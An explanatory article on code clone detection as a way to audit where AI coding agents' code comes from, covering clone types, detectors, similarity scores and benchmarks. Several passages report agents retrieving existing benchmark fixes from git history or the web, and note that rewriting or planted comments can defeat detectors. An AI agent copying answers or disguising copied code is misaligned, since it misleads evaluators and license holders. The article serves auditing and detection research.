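# Using code clone detection to audit where code written by AI agents comes from

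## What a provenance audit asks, and the four types of code clone

Code clone detection is the branch of software engineering that finds code clones, which are pieces of code that are the same as, or similar to, other pieces under a stated definition of similarity. Maintenance teams look for clones because a bug in one copy is probably in the others too, and investigators of plagiarism and copyright disputes use the same tools. People now also use these tools to find out where AI-generated code came from.

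Suppose a coding agent, which is a language model with tools to read and edit files and run commands, submits a new function to a software project. The function's provenance is the source it derives from, if any, and the route by which it was derived. A clone detector measures only how similar two pieces of code are, so an auditor who finds a match still has to infer the function's history from that similarity.

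Licences are one reason to trace where code came from. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code on stated conditions. Permissive licences require little more than keeping the author's notice, while a copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a derived work to do so under the same terms. A developer who copies from a web page can often tell whose code it is, but *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico et al., 2025) points out that code from a language model often arrives without that information. Security is another reason. Copied code can bring bugs with it, and code that a model only consults can also introduce them. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment in which one poisoned sample in a model's reference collection led to vulnerabilities in 48% of the code it generated. People who oversee agents also need the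 code's history when they reconstruct an incident, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a label at the point of review that records how each piece of code was produced. Developers disagree about how much this history matters. One participant in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) did not care about the source of code that "works and it looks good", while another wanted the AI history to decide which sections to check harder.

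### Three routes to similar code

A language model predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) from the tokens before it. Its developers adjust its numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. For models that write code, much of that text is public source code. StarCoder2, for example, was trained on The Stack v2, an open dataset drawn from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. A model can retain some passages well enough to write them out again, even though its weights do not store the training text as files.

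A coding agent can use what it reads while working as well as what its model learned in training. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a program around the model, called the harness, gives it a command line, file editing and sometimes a web browser. The harness runs the model in a loop until the model signals that it is done or the budget runs out.

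A model can reproduce code from its weights without access to the source during the task. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Each model saw a task's identifier and a few pieces of the bug description, but no repository files, reference fix or tests. Human experts then revealed the description piece by piece and checked the model's answers for details that the prompt had not supplied. Every model tested recalled concrete lines of the fix or content of the tests for more than 18% of the tasks, and gave clear evidence of leakage, sometimes only the right file name, on more than 65%. Those projects are widely used and appear repeatedly in training data, so the rate for ordinary code may be much lower.

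An agent can also copy code during the task, even if it never saw that code in training. It may find the code in its workspace, in the source of a library the project depends on, or on the web. Le and colleagues saw agents search for a bug's issue number and retrieve the existing fix word for word. The agent may also find code in the project's history in git, the version-control system that stores each past change as a commit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes how benchmark containers can retain commits from after the bug was reported, so an ordinary command such as `git log -p` reveals the solution to a model that never memorised it.

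*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measures how much this matters by running eight models on 300 tasks with the same agent software, before and after removing the later commits. No model scored higher after the removal. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Some of the smaller drops could be ordinary variation between runs, and a lower score is only indirect evidence of copying, but it is hard to see why all eight models would fail to improve if none had been reading the answers.

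The remaining route is independent arrival, where two authors write similar code because the task encourages it. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) calls this cloning by accident. A library may require everyone who uses it to make the same calls in the same order, or two developers may happen to write the same logic. The survey also includes programmers who unknowingly repeat a solution from memory. This counts as experience in a person, but in a language model it lies somewhere between independent arrival and reproduction from the weights, and the finished code may not show which description fits better.

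How much accidental similarity an auditor should expect depends heavily on the length of the matching code. *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, by Gabel and Su, measured how much of each of 6,000 C, C++ and Java projects, totaling 420 million lines, could be assembled from runs of tokens in the others. The study excluded duplicate files and files with identical names to focus on incidental similarity. The table gives the range of the median project's share across the three languages, first with names exactly as written and then with consistent renaming allowed.

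| Length of the matching run | Names as written | Renaming allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about one line) | 55–70% | about 98% |
| 20 tokens | 3–10% | 48–72% |
| 35 tokens | 1–4% | 10–23% |
| 77 tokens | 0–2% | 2–5% |

A single line of code is almost never unique, so a match on one line is very weak evidence of copying. Accidental matches are rare at 77 tokens, and Gabel and Su interpret most of the matches that remain at that length as deliberate copies.

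Whole programs written independently differ in their text even when they do the same job. Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010), in *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, asked about 400 computer science students, most of them in small teams, to write a checker for email addresses in Java, under supervision to prevent copying between teams. Of the submissions, 109 compiled and passed the tests. The researchers ran two clone detectors on them with settings far looser than anyone would use in practice. The detector that found more similarity could process only 50 of the programs, and it matched under 1% of pairs as full clones and under 10% on any fragment. This is encouraging for an auditor, since a long textual match between independent programs looks unlikely. But *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?* notes that the experiment covered one specification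 in one language, and the programmers were students. A language model tends towards common solutions, and its output may resemble existing code more than the student programs resembled one another. An audit therefore needs a control, a program written for the same task by someone without the original at hand, to show how much similarity the task produces by itself.

### The four types on one function

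Code clones are usually divided into four types by degree of similarity. In *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, Svajlenko and Roy (2020) write a clone pair as a triple (f₁, f₂, τ), where f₁ and f₂ are code fragments and τ is the type of similarity between them. For example, f₁ could be the following Python function, which adds up the even numbers in a list.

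```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
    return total
```

A Type 1 clone is identical apart from layout and comments.

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0

    for x in numbers:    # go through the list
        if x%2 == 0:
            total += x
    return total
```

A Type 2 clone may also have different names and different literal values, such as numbers and strings. Its structure stays the same.

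```python
def add_evens(values):
    acc = 0
    for v in values:
        if v % 2 == 0:
            acc += v
    return acc
```

Type 2 clones can differ in their literals, so they can also behave differently. Changing the 2 to a 3 makes the function add up multiples of three, but the result is still a Type 2 clone of the original.

In a Type 3 clone the author has added, removed or changed whole statements. Here there is one new line.

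```python
def add_evens(values):
    acc = 0
    for v in values:
        v = abs(v)
        if v % 2 == 0:
            acc += v
    return acc
```

Given a list containing only −2, the original returns −2 and this version returns 2, so two fragments can share nearly all their text and still behave differently.

A Type 4 clone has the same or similar behaviour in different code.

```python
def add_evens(values):
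    return sum(v * (1 - v % 2) for v in values)
```

This version drops the loop, the condition and the running total. It multiplies each number by 1 if the number is even and by 0 if it is odd, so the sum is the same.

Svajlenko and Roy consider Types 1 and 2 well defined and Types 3 and 4 fuzzy. Researchers do not agree on how much text a Type 3 pair must share. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one common measure, the ratio of unchanged lines to all lines. If we ignore the new names, the Type 3 example keeps six lines out of seven, a ratio of about 0.86, but the definition of Type 3 sets no cut-off.

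Type 4 has a similar problem, because whether two pieces of code behave the same depends on which inputs are considered. The one-line version above agrees with the loop on every list of integers, but on a list containing only 2.5, the loop returns 0 and the one-liner returns 1.25. Li and colleagues illustrate the types with a loop that adds the integers from 1 to n, and for Type 4 they replace it with the formula n(n + 1)/2. These also differ on some inputs. At n = −2, the loop gives 0 and the formula gives 1. Most people would probably call both pairs clones, but someone has to decide which inputs to compare.

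The definitions set no minimum clone size, so tools set their own to exclude trivial matches. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) uses the common minimum of six lines or 50 tokens. The example function has six lines but only 26 tokens, so one tool might report it and another might skip it. Gabel and Su's figures suggest that code this short is quite likely to match other code by chance, at least in the languages they measured.

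### Where the types stop short of history

The terms people often use to discuss AI-written code seem to match the clone types. Regurgitation, output that repeats training data word for word or nearly so, will usually show up as a Type 1 clone. A near-copy is a Type 2 or Type 3 clone that derives from its source, and a semantic clone is a Type 4 clone. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) similarly treat Type 1 clones as verbatim recitation and Type 2 clones as a model fitting its training data to the user's project by changing the names.

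A clone type alone can't show that code is a "regurgitation" or a "near-copy", because those terms are claims about how the code was produced, and (f₁, f₂, τ) doesn't record who wrote what, when, or with what on the screen. Any competent programmer might write `sum_even` exactly as above, and the result would be a Type 1 clone of a function that the programmer had never seen. Conversely, an agent could read the original and deliberately produce the one-line version. That would be source-conditioned rewriting, meaning that the original was available in the workspace, but a text comparison would find very little similarity. The dispute over chardet, a Python library, is about a rewrite done with a coding agent and what the agent drew on.

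Similarity also doesn't show which fragment came first, and Roy and Cordy observe that it is hard to tell which is the original once the code is in place. This is even harder with AI-written code, because a matching web page may itself be the output of a model. Bifolco and colleagues, whose tool finds web pages similar to a given snippet, list checking for model-generated pages as future work.

Researchers have dealt with the gap in different ways. Juergens and colleagues coined the word "simion" for their student programs because "clone" implies descent from a common ancestor. *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023), a study of what developers copy from the programming forum Stack Overflow, leaves out Type 4 because similar behaviour is too weak a basis for a claim of reuse. Gurioli and colleagues stop at Type 2. They argue that a Type 3 or Type 4 fragment could be a transformation of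 one source or a generalisation over many, so there may be no unique true source for a search to find. That limit seems right for building a test set, where every query needs a correct answer, but it would be a poor one for an audit, since a model, or a person who wants to hide the source, can easily change a few statements.

### Provenance tracking and its neighbours

Several kinds of audit begin by comparing code and are easy to confuse. Gurioli and colleagues distinguish the first four in the table. The last row, telling human-written code from machine-written code, is a separate line of work. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance for language models, also covers it.

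| Task | Question | Evidence it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracking | Which files in a known collection might this code come from? | A search of the collection |
| Memorisation auditing | What has the model retained from its training data? | Tests on the model itself |
| Plagiarism detection | Was the reuse improper? | Similarity, plus credit, licence and context |
| Authorship attribution | Who wrote it? | Coding style, or the records of an identified source |
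| Detection of AI-written text | Did a person or a model write it? | Style, or a record of how the code was made |

An answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. The search tool that Gurioli and colleagues built returns a ranked list of candidate sources, but they state that it does not establish that a resemblance results from memorisation. A file's presence in the training data does not establish memorisation either, because a model can train on a file and retain nothing recognisable from it. According to Li and colleagues, most methods for detecting training data count only exact matches, so they exclude a file that has been reformatted, even though reformatting is only a Type 1 change.

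Correctly detecting that a model wrote a function does not show where the code came from. The function might be new or a copy of a copyleft file, and a person could have pasted in the same file by hand. AI-written code is also hard to recognise by eye. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers were unreliable at recognising machine-generated code without help, though they searched and verified more once someone told them which code was machine-generated.

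An auditor's findings depend as much on what the auditor can access as on how the code is compared. To trace code back to a model's training data, the auditor needs that data or a searchable index of it, and Gurioli and colleagues argue that every after-the-fact method has this requirement. Bifolco and colleagues search the web instead, which works for closed models, but they present their results as evidence of similarity, not a guarantee of origin. To check for copying during the task, an auditor can use the session record, which contains the run's prompts, files read, tool calls and edits. If the agent's operator kept this record, the auditor can see whether the agent opened the matching file before it wrote the function, even if the model's developer discloses nothing.

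## How detectors compare two pieces of code

Every clone detector discards some of the detail in code and compares what remains. A detector that discards names can still match a copy whose variables have been renamed, but unrelated code also looks more alike to it, as Gabel and Su's figures showed. The main families of detectors differ in what they discard, which determines the clone types they catch and the edits that cause them to miss a copy.

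### Normalised text and tokens

The simplest method removes comments and layout from each function, computes a hash of the rest and looks for equal hashes. A hash is a number calculated from a text so that equal texts always have equal hashes, and different texts rarely do if the range of possible numbers is large enough. This method finds Type 1 clones. If the detector first replaces every name and literal with a placeholder, it also finds Type 2 clones. For example, `sum_even` from the previous section then gets the same hash as its renamed copy.

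Comparing hashes misses Type 3 clones because one added statement changes the hash. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017) gives typical cases, such as pasting in a block and then adapting a variable or adding a line for debugging.

Other detectors tolerate such edits. CCFinder, from 2002, replaces names with placeholders and looks for long runs of tokens (names, keywords, literals and symbols) that two files share. An added statement splits a match into two shorter ones. NiCad prints each function in a standard layout and measures how many lines two functions share in the same order, so it can find Type 3 clones that differ by up to a chosen amount.

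SourcererCC ignores the order of tokens and counts how many two blocks of code have in common. Sajnani, Saini and colleagues designed it for very large collections and ran it on 250 million lines of code with a standard workstation (*SourcererCC*, 2015). We can apply this kind of counting to the previous section's examples by counting only keywords, names and literals, then dividing the number of shared tokens by the size of the larger block. The renamed function `add_evens` has 17 such tokens. The Type 3 version adds a line with three more, so the two share 17 tokens out of 20, or 85%. But `add_evens` shares only 8 of its 17 tokens with the original `sum_even`, or 47%, mostly because its names were changed. The one-line Type 4 version shares 5 of the original's 17 tokens, or 29%. With the 80% threshold in *Stack Overflow in Github*, only the pair that differs by the added line would count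 as a match.

Comparing every block with every other would take too long in a large collection. *SourcererCC and SourcererCC-I* (2016) describes an index that avoids most of these comparisons. Suppose two blocks of ten tokens must share at least eight. Then at most two tokens of either block can be missing from the other, so if the tool sorts the tokens of both blocks in the same order, the first three tokens of each must have at least one in common. The index therefore needs only three tokens per block, and the tool compares only blocks that share one of them. During each comparison, it tracks the highest and lowest similarity still possible, and stops as soon as the highest falls below the required threshold or the lowest reaches it.

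### Matching runs of tokens

JPlag is a tool for finding copied student programs, and people now cite its scores in disputes about AI rewrites. *JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Phlippsen, 2000) describes how the tool first turns each program into a string of tokens that represent its structure. The Java statement `int count = 0;` becomes two tokens, one for a variable definition and one for an assignment. The tokens leave out names, types, values and all expressions except assignments and method calls.

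JPlag then tries to cover one token string with pieces of the other, using an algorithm called greedy string tiling:

1. Find the longest run of tokens that occurs in both strings and doesn't overlap an earlier match.
2. Mark those tokens in both strings, so that no later match can use them.
3. Repeat until no remaining run reaches a minimum length, which was nine tokens by default in the 2000 version.

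Moving whole functions around doesn't hide a copy, because a run of tokens can match at any position. Pasting in the same function repeatedly doesn't inflate the score either, because each token can match only once. In the worst case, the running time grows with the cube of the program's length, but JPlag uses hashes to find likely matches, and in practice the time is close to linear.

JPlag catches Type 1 and Type 2 clones, and Type 3 clones whose edits are far enough apart. A single new token breaks a run of matching tokens, and JPlag discards the pieces on either side if they are shorter than the minimum. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two edits that preserve a method's behaviour break the match into four pieces. All four are shorter than the example's minimum of three tokens, so the similarity is 0%.

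Hiding a whole program requires such edits nearly everywhere. Prechelt and colleagues thought few plagiarists would bother, and tested this by asking volunteers to disguise a program with a little effort. They received 40 disguised copies of a simple graphical game, and only one differed from related programs as much as independently written programs differed from one another. That was reassuring when people edited by hand, but software can now make the same edits in seconds.

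### Winnowing by hand

JPlag compares programs in pairs, so 50 programs require 1,225 comparisons. MOSS, a plagiarism detection service that Alex Aiken has run since 1997, instead stores a fingerprint for each file. The fingerprint is a small set of hashes, chosen by a method called winnowing so that files sharing text also share hashes. *Winnowing*, by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, demonstrates the method on a line from a song, which becomes the 21-character string `adorunrunrunadorunrun` after removing spaces and punctuation and converting capitals to lowercase.

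The first step is to list every run of k consecutive characters, known as a k-gram. With k = 5 there are 17 of them, starting with `adoru`, `dorun` and `orunr`. The second step is to hash each one. The example uses small invented numbers, shown here next to their 5-grams:

```
adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98   nrunr 50
runru 17   unrun 98   nruna 8    runad 88   unado 67   nador 39
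adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98
```

Equal k-grams have equal hashes. For instance, `runru` occurs three times and its hash is 17 each time.

Storing every hash could make the index larger than the files. Winnowing therefore slides a window of w hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost of the smallest if they tie. With w = 4 there are 14 windows, but neighbouring windows often keep the same hash. The table counts positions from 0.

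| Windows starting at | First of these windows | Hash kept | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | 17, 98, 50, 17 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 to 8 | 50, 17, 98, 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 to 11 | 88, 67, 39, 77 | 39 | 11 |
| 12 to 13 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | 15 |

The text's fingerprint consists of these five hashes, with their positions.

Suppose another file also contains `runrunad`. These eight characters contain four 5-grams, whose hashes (17, 98, 8 and 88) fill one window. Winnowing chooses a hash based only on what is in the window, so it keeps the hash 8 in both files. In general, a run of w + k − 1 characters contains w k-grams, enough to fill a window. Winnowing is therefore certain to find any shared run of at least that length, which is 8 characters here. It may miss a shared run of five to seven characters, and it ignores anything shorter.

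Simpler ways of choosing hashes give no such guarantee. If a tool keeps every fourth hash, one extra character at the start of a file shifts all the positions, and the old and new versions may have no fingerprints in common. Keeping only the hashes divisible by some number avoids this problem but can leave long gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues kept the hashes divisible by 50 in a test on 500,000 web pages, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters had no fingerprint.

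To provide this guarantee, winnowing keeps an average of 2/(w + 1) of the hashes if they are random. Two neighbouring windows cover w + 1 hashes between them, and the second adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is the one that just left the window or the one that just entered it. The chance of this is 2/(w + 1). For w = 100 that is 1.98%, and the share measured on the web pages was 1.99%. Schleimer and colleagues prove that no method that chooses from the contents of each window alone can keep less than 1.5/(w + 1) of the hashes.

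Winnowing finds Type 1 clones and the unchanged stretches of Type 3 clones when applied to plain characters. Renaming would defeat it, so a tool for code replaces names before hashing. Early versions of MOSS checked whether one set of names mapped consistently onto another. Schleimer and colleagues found that replacing every name with the same constant and increasing k by one worked just as well. Edits still defeat the method if they leave no unchanged run of w + k − 1 characters.

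Gurioli and colleagues use k = 5 and w = 4 in their search tool, which gives a guaranteed length of eight characters. That is very short for code (`sum_even` alone has eight), so one shared fingerprint is almost no evidence of copying. They also keep only 16 bits of each hash, which allows 65,536 different values, so many unrelated k-grams in a large collection will have the same hash. The tool therefore ranks files by Jaccard similarity, the number of fingerprints two files share divided by the number of different fingerprints across both.

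### Syntax trees and data-flow graphs

A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest. In the tree for `sum_even`, the function is at the top, with an assignment, a loop and a return statement below it. The `if` is below the loop, and the addition is below the `if`. A detector can look for identical subtrees in two programs, or count the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. If the detector ignores names, a Type 2 clone has the same tree as the original, and a Type 3 clone with an extra statement has one extra branch. Reordering statements or using another kind of loop changes the tree, even if the program behaves the same.

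A data-flow graph links each value to the places that use it. Before comparing two pieces of code, a detector can use the graph to remove statements whose results are never used and to put statements that don't depend on each other in a standard order.

Maisch and colleagues combine trees and graphs in Nocte, which prepares programs for JPlag. Nocte builds a single graph from the syntax tree, the order of evaluation and the dependencies, then applies 14 rewriting rules until none changes anything. One rule turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop, and another replaces any variable used only once with its value. Nocte also removes unused statements, sorts the rest and converts the graph back into tokens. In the example where JPlag found 0% similarity, the two versions become identical.

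Methods like this can catch Type 4 clones only when the rules turn both pieces into the same code. The loop in `sum_even` and the one-line version would still look very different, because no rule replaces an `if` with a multiplication. Nocte's rules are also written for Java, and Maisch and colleagues expect other languages to need their own.

### Learned embeddings

An embedding model turns a piece of code into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Its developers train it so that similar pieces of code get vectors with similar directions. Detectors usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

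SourceTracker, the embedding model in Gurioli and colleagues' search tool, turns each piece of code into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each training example paired a 60-token fragment with the complete snippet it came from. In half of the examples, random strings replaced some of the fragment's frequent words, mostly names. Training used batches of 2,048 pairs, moving each fragment's vector towards its own snippet's vector and away from those of the other 2,047 snippets. SourceTracker therefore specialises in Type 1 and Type 2 clones. Other models are designed to find Type 4 clones. ASTNN encodes pieces of the syntax tree, while CodeBERT learns from both code and ordinary language before further training on clone pairs.

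It is hard to predict which edits will defeat an embedding, because that depends on the training examples. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ASTNN and CodeBERT became much less accurate on clone datasets other than the one used to train them. A cosine similarity also doesn't show which lines match, so it is poor evidence to show a developer or a court. Gurioli and colleagues use embeddings only to select 100 candidates from a large collection, then rank those with winnowing.

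### Language models as judges

An auditor can also show both pieces of code to a language model and ask whether they are clones. This can catch all four types, because the model can take into account what the code does.

When a language model is asked whether two programs are clones, its accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested five models, all since superseded, on pairs of solutions to programming competition problems. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches that are reported) and has a maximum of 1. When the prompt asked whether two programs solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Mistral 7B scored 0.47. When the prompt instead asked for a detailed reasoning process about whether the programs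 were code clones, GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 0.38 and Mistral 7B's rose to 0.93.

Newer models are far more capable, but the prompt still has to define "clone". When asked the question about identical problems, every model in the same study rejected some pairs that were identical after normalising the names. Zhu and colleagues suggest that different function names may have misled the models.

The models also differed in consistency. Over five runs, o3-mini gave the same verdict on more than 90% of pairs with every prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict at least once on 40% or more. An auditor who relies on a judge should therefore record the prompt, the model version and every answer. Deleting comments first is also wise, because the model reads them and someone could write one to influence the verdict.

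Judging every pair in a large collection would be slow and expensive, so Zhu and colleagues recommend using conventional detectors to narrow the candidates. To test whether two functions behave the same, running both on the same inputs is more direct than asking a model.

### Turning matches into a percentage

Most tools report how much two files match as a percentage, which can be calculated in several ways. Suppose one file has 1,000 tokens, another has 200, and they share 150.

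| Formula | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the larger file | 150 / 1,000 | 15% |
| Coverage of the smaller file | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| Mean of the two coverages | (15% + 75%) / 2 | 45% |
| Twice the match over the combined length | 300 / 1,200 | 25% |

These formulas agree when the files have the same length, and they differ more as the lengths move apart.

Prechelt and colleagues defined similarity as twice the matched length divided by the combined length of the two programs, so that 100% means the two token strings are equivalent. They also considered using the coverage of the shorter program, which would give 100% even to a program that someone had copied whole and then extended. Later descriptions of JPlag use another formula. *Match ranking*, an older JPlag help page, defines average similarity as the mean of the two coverages. It also offers the larger coverage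 for programs that differ greatly in size, as happens when someone pads a copy with unused code. For the two files above, the "JPlag similarity" could be 25%, 45% or 75%, depending on the formula.

Using the larger of the two coverages instead of their mean can change the verdict. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had coding agents rewrite open-source projects and used the mean as their main score. Of 54 ground-up rewrites, 42 were less than 25% similar to the original by the mean, but only 35 were by the larger coverage. In another part of the study, one rewrite scored 21.8% by the mean and 45.2% by the larger coverage.

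An audit should report the length and coverage of both the suspected source and the new file. The source's coverage is the share of it that reappears in the new file, and the new file's coverage is the share of it that has a match in the source. When a large file contains one copied function, the function's coverage is high and the file's is low.

### Minimum length, boilerplate and unit

A minimum match length filters out short accidental matches, but a high minimum makes copies easier to hide. Prechelt and colleagues tried values from 3 to 40 and found that 7 to 11 worked best across their program sets. Moumoula and colleagues used 12, JPlag's more recent default for Python.

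Each JPlag token covers much more code than the tokens Gabel and Su counted. A ten-line Java program in the 2000 report has about 55 ordinary tokens but only 12 JPlag tokens, so a nine-token JPlag match in such code covers roughly 40 ordinary tokens. Gabel and Su still found a fair number of matches between projects at about that length when they allowed names to differ. JPlag ignores more than names, so accidental matches may well be more common with JPlag than in their study.

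Choosing a similarity cut-off is hardest for short programs. In one exercise studied by Prechelt and colleagues, the solutions averaged 43 lines, and 6 of the 1,770 pairs looked copied. Reporting every pair with at least 39% similarity caught all six, but also flagged 28 pairs that were probably not copied. Raising the cut-off to 68% removed the false alarms but missed five of the six.

Boilerplate is code that many programs share for ordinary reasons. In a class, it is often a template from the teacher. In a software project, it includes licence notices, code that a framework requires and files that a tool generates. MOSS fingerprints known boilerplate separately and discards any match with it. Gurioli and colleagues have no list of known boilerplate, so they ignore every hash that appears in more than 0.5% of files. This filter may also hide a function that thousands of projects have copied,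 so an auditor should record what it removed.

The size of the units a detector compares affects which copies it finds. Suppose an agent copies a 150-token function into a 1,000-token file in a repository of 50,000 tokens. The copy makes up 100% of the function, 15% of the file and 0.3% of the repository, so it would barely affect a comparison of whole repositories. Comparing functions would find it, but might miss a copy that the agent had split across several functions. Comparing snippets of a few lines would find most of the pieces, along with many accidental matches. It makes sense to search in small units and then report how much of each file and repository the matches cover.

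A repository's score also depends on which files the auditor includes. Moumoula and colleagues left out tests, installed packages and caches, but one ground-up rewrite still scored 75%. They attribute this to original files that the agent had left next to the new ones.

### Detectors against automated rewriting

In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) used six sets of student programs to test JPlag on copies that software had disguised. When a tool inserted statements that had no effect, the median similarity between a copy and its source fell to between 5% and 20%, depending on the set. In one set, the copies resembled their sources slightly less than unrelated student programs resembled one another.

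They then added two defences to JPlag. One uses the dependencies between statements to remove unused code and put the rest in a standard order. It raised the median similarity to at least 97% on the four Java sets, but only to about 40% on the two C++ sets. The other merges neighbouring matches across small gaps, whatever caused the gaps. With both defences, the C++ copies reached about 74%. Merging also raised the median similarity of unrelated programs by up to 6.6 percentage points, a fairly small increase.

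Automated refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour, is harder to undo. Using Nocte, Maisch and colleagues found that the median similarity between refactored copies and their sources was 76 to 92 percentage points higher than the median similarity between unrelated programs. However, they tested only kinds of refactoring that Nocte has rules for.

A language model isn't limited to a known list of edits. When GPT-4 rewrote the student programs, Nocte was barely better than ordinary JPlag. Merging matches helped a little more, and Sağlam and Schmid report that their defences widened the gap between copies and unrelated programs by up to 19 percentage points. GPT-4's rewrites were easier to detect than the algorithmic ones, and nothing ensured that the rewritten programs still worked. But GPT-4 is an old model, and a current coding agent can run tests and repair what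 it breaks, so these results probably understate the problem. Maisch, Hagel and Bartel (2025) propose using biologists' methods for aligning genetic sequences, so that similar kinds of token can match even when they aren't identical.

Sağlam and Schmid argue against judging detectors by a fixed similarity threshold, because typical scores vary from one set of programs to another. They instead compare the scores of copies with those of unrelated programs, and an auditor can do the same. In Moumoula and colleagues' study, rewrites of different projects were up to 10.5% similar, so a score of 8% there would not distinguish a copy from unrelated code.

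If an auditor compares AI-written code only with programs that people wrote, some of the style that AI-written programs share could be mistaken for copying. Maisch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 tic-tac-toe programs from the assignment text alone. With Nocte and match merging, the median similarity of these programs to one another was 29%, about 20 percentage points higher than for the students' programs. A fairer control would include programs written by a similar model that had no access to the suspected source.

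## What clone benchmarks test, and how far their scores carry over

A clone benchmark is a set of code pairs labeled "clone" or "not a clone". Researchers score a detector by how often it agrees with the labels. An auditor choosing a detector will probably start from these scores, but many labels in the most popular benchmark are wrong. Even correct labels record only whether two pieces of code are similar, not whether one was copied from the other.

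### Precision and recall on a small example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs, and 20 of them are clones. A detector reports 15 pairs, of which 12 are clones and 3 are false alarms.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 12 / 15 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 12 / 20 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) | 0.69 |

These scores depend on the mix of pairs as well as on the detector. If a share p of the pairs are clones, a program that labels every pair a clone has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.33 in the example, but it would be 0.67 if half the pairs were clones and 0.95 if 90% were. An F1 of 0.6 could therefore be a good result, or it could be worse than labeling every pair a clone. Precision also drops when clones are rarer than in the benchmark, as they usually are in a real project.

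Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing which clones the detector missed. One well-known early benchmark pooled the reports of six detectors, and its creators checked 2% of them by hand. Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues object in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones* that a clone missed by all six tools can never enter such a benchmark. This makes recall look higher than it is and gives the six tools an unfair advantage over later ones.

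### How BigCloneBench came about

Svajlenko and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for methods (Java's functions) that do a particular job, without using any clone detector. Their benchmark, BigCloneBench, draws on a collection of Java code from 25,000 open-source projects. The first version covered ten jobs, which they call functionalities, and later versions cover 43. For each functionality, they took these steps:

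1. They wrote a short specification and collected a few example methods. For bubble sort, a simple sorting algorithm, they had six examples.
2. They searched the collection for a telltale pattern. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items, so they looked for statements like `arr[j] = arr[j+1]` with any variable names, and found 551 candidates.
3. Judges read each candidate and decided whether it implemented the functionality. For bubble sort, 163 did.
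4. The accepted methods and the examples formed one group, and every pair within the group became a clone pair. Every rejected method paired with an example became a non-clone pair.

The last step produces a huge number of pairs, because n methods form n(n − 1)/2 of them. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) reports that, for copying a file, 3,084 accepted methods and 6 examples form 4,772,505 clone pairs. That is more than half of the benchmark's 8,915,130 clone pairs. The benchmark has only 288,367 non-clone pairs. Nobody checked any of these pairs by hand, since the judges looked only at single methods.

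Software then assigned each clone pair a type. It identified Types 1 and 2 by normalising the code and looking for identical methods. For every other pair, it calculated the share of each method's normalised lines that also appeared in the other method, and kept the smaller of the two shares.

| Smaller share of lines in common | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Very strong Type 3 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Strong Type 3 |
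| 0.5 to 0.7 | Moderate Type 3 |
| Below 0.5 | Weak Type 3 or Type 4 |

We can apply this rule to the six-line Python function `sum_even`. The Type 3 version with the added `abs` line shares six of its seven lines with the original, so the smaller share is 6/7, or 0.86, and the pair is strong Type 3. The Type 4 version has a one-line body and shares only the `def` line with the original. That is one of its two lines and one of the original's six, so the smaller share is 1/6, or 0.17. This puts the pair in the lowest band, which contains about 95% of BigCloneBench's clone pairs.

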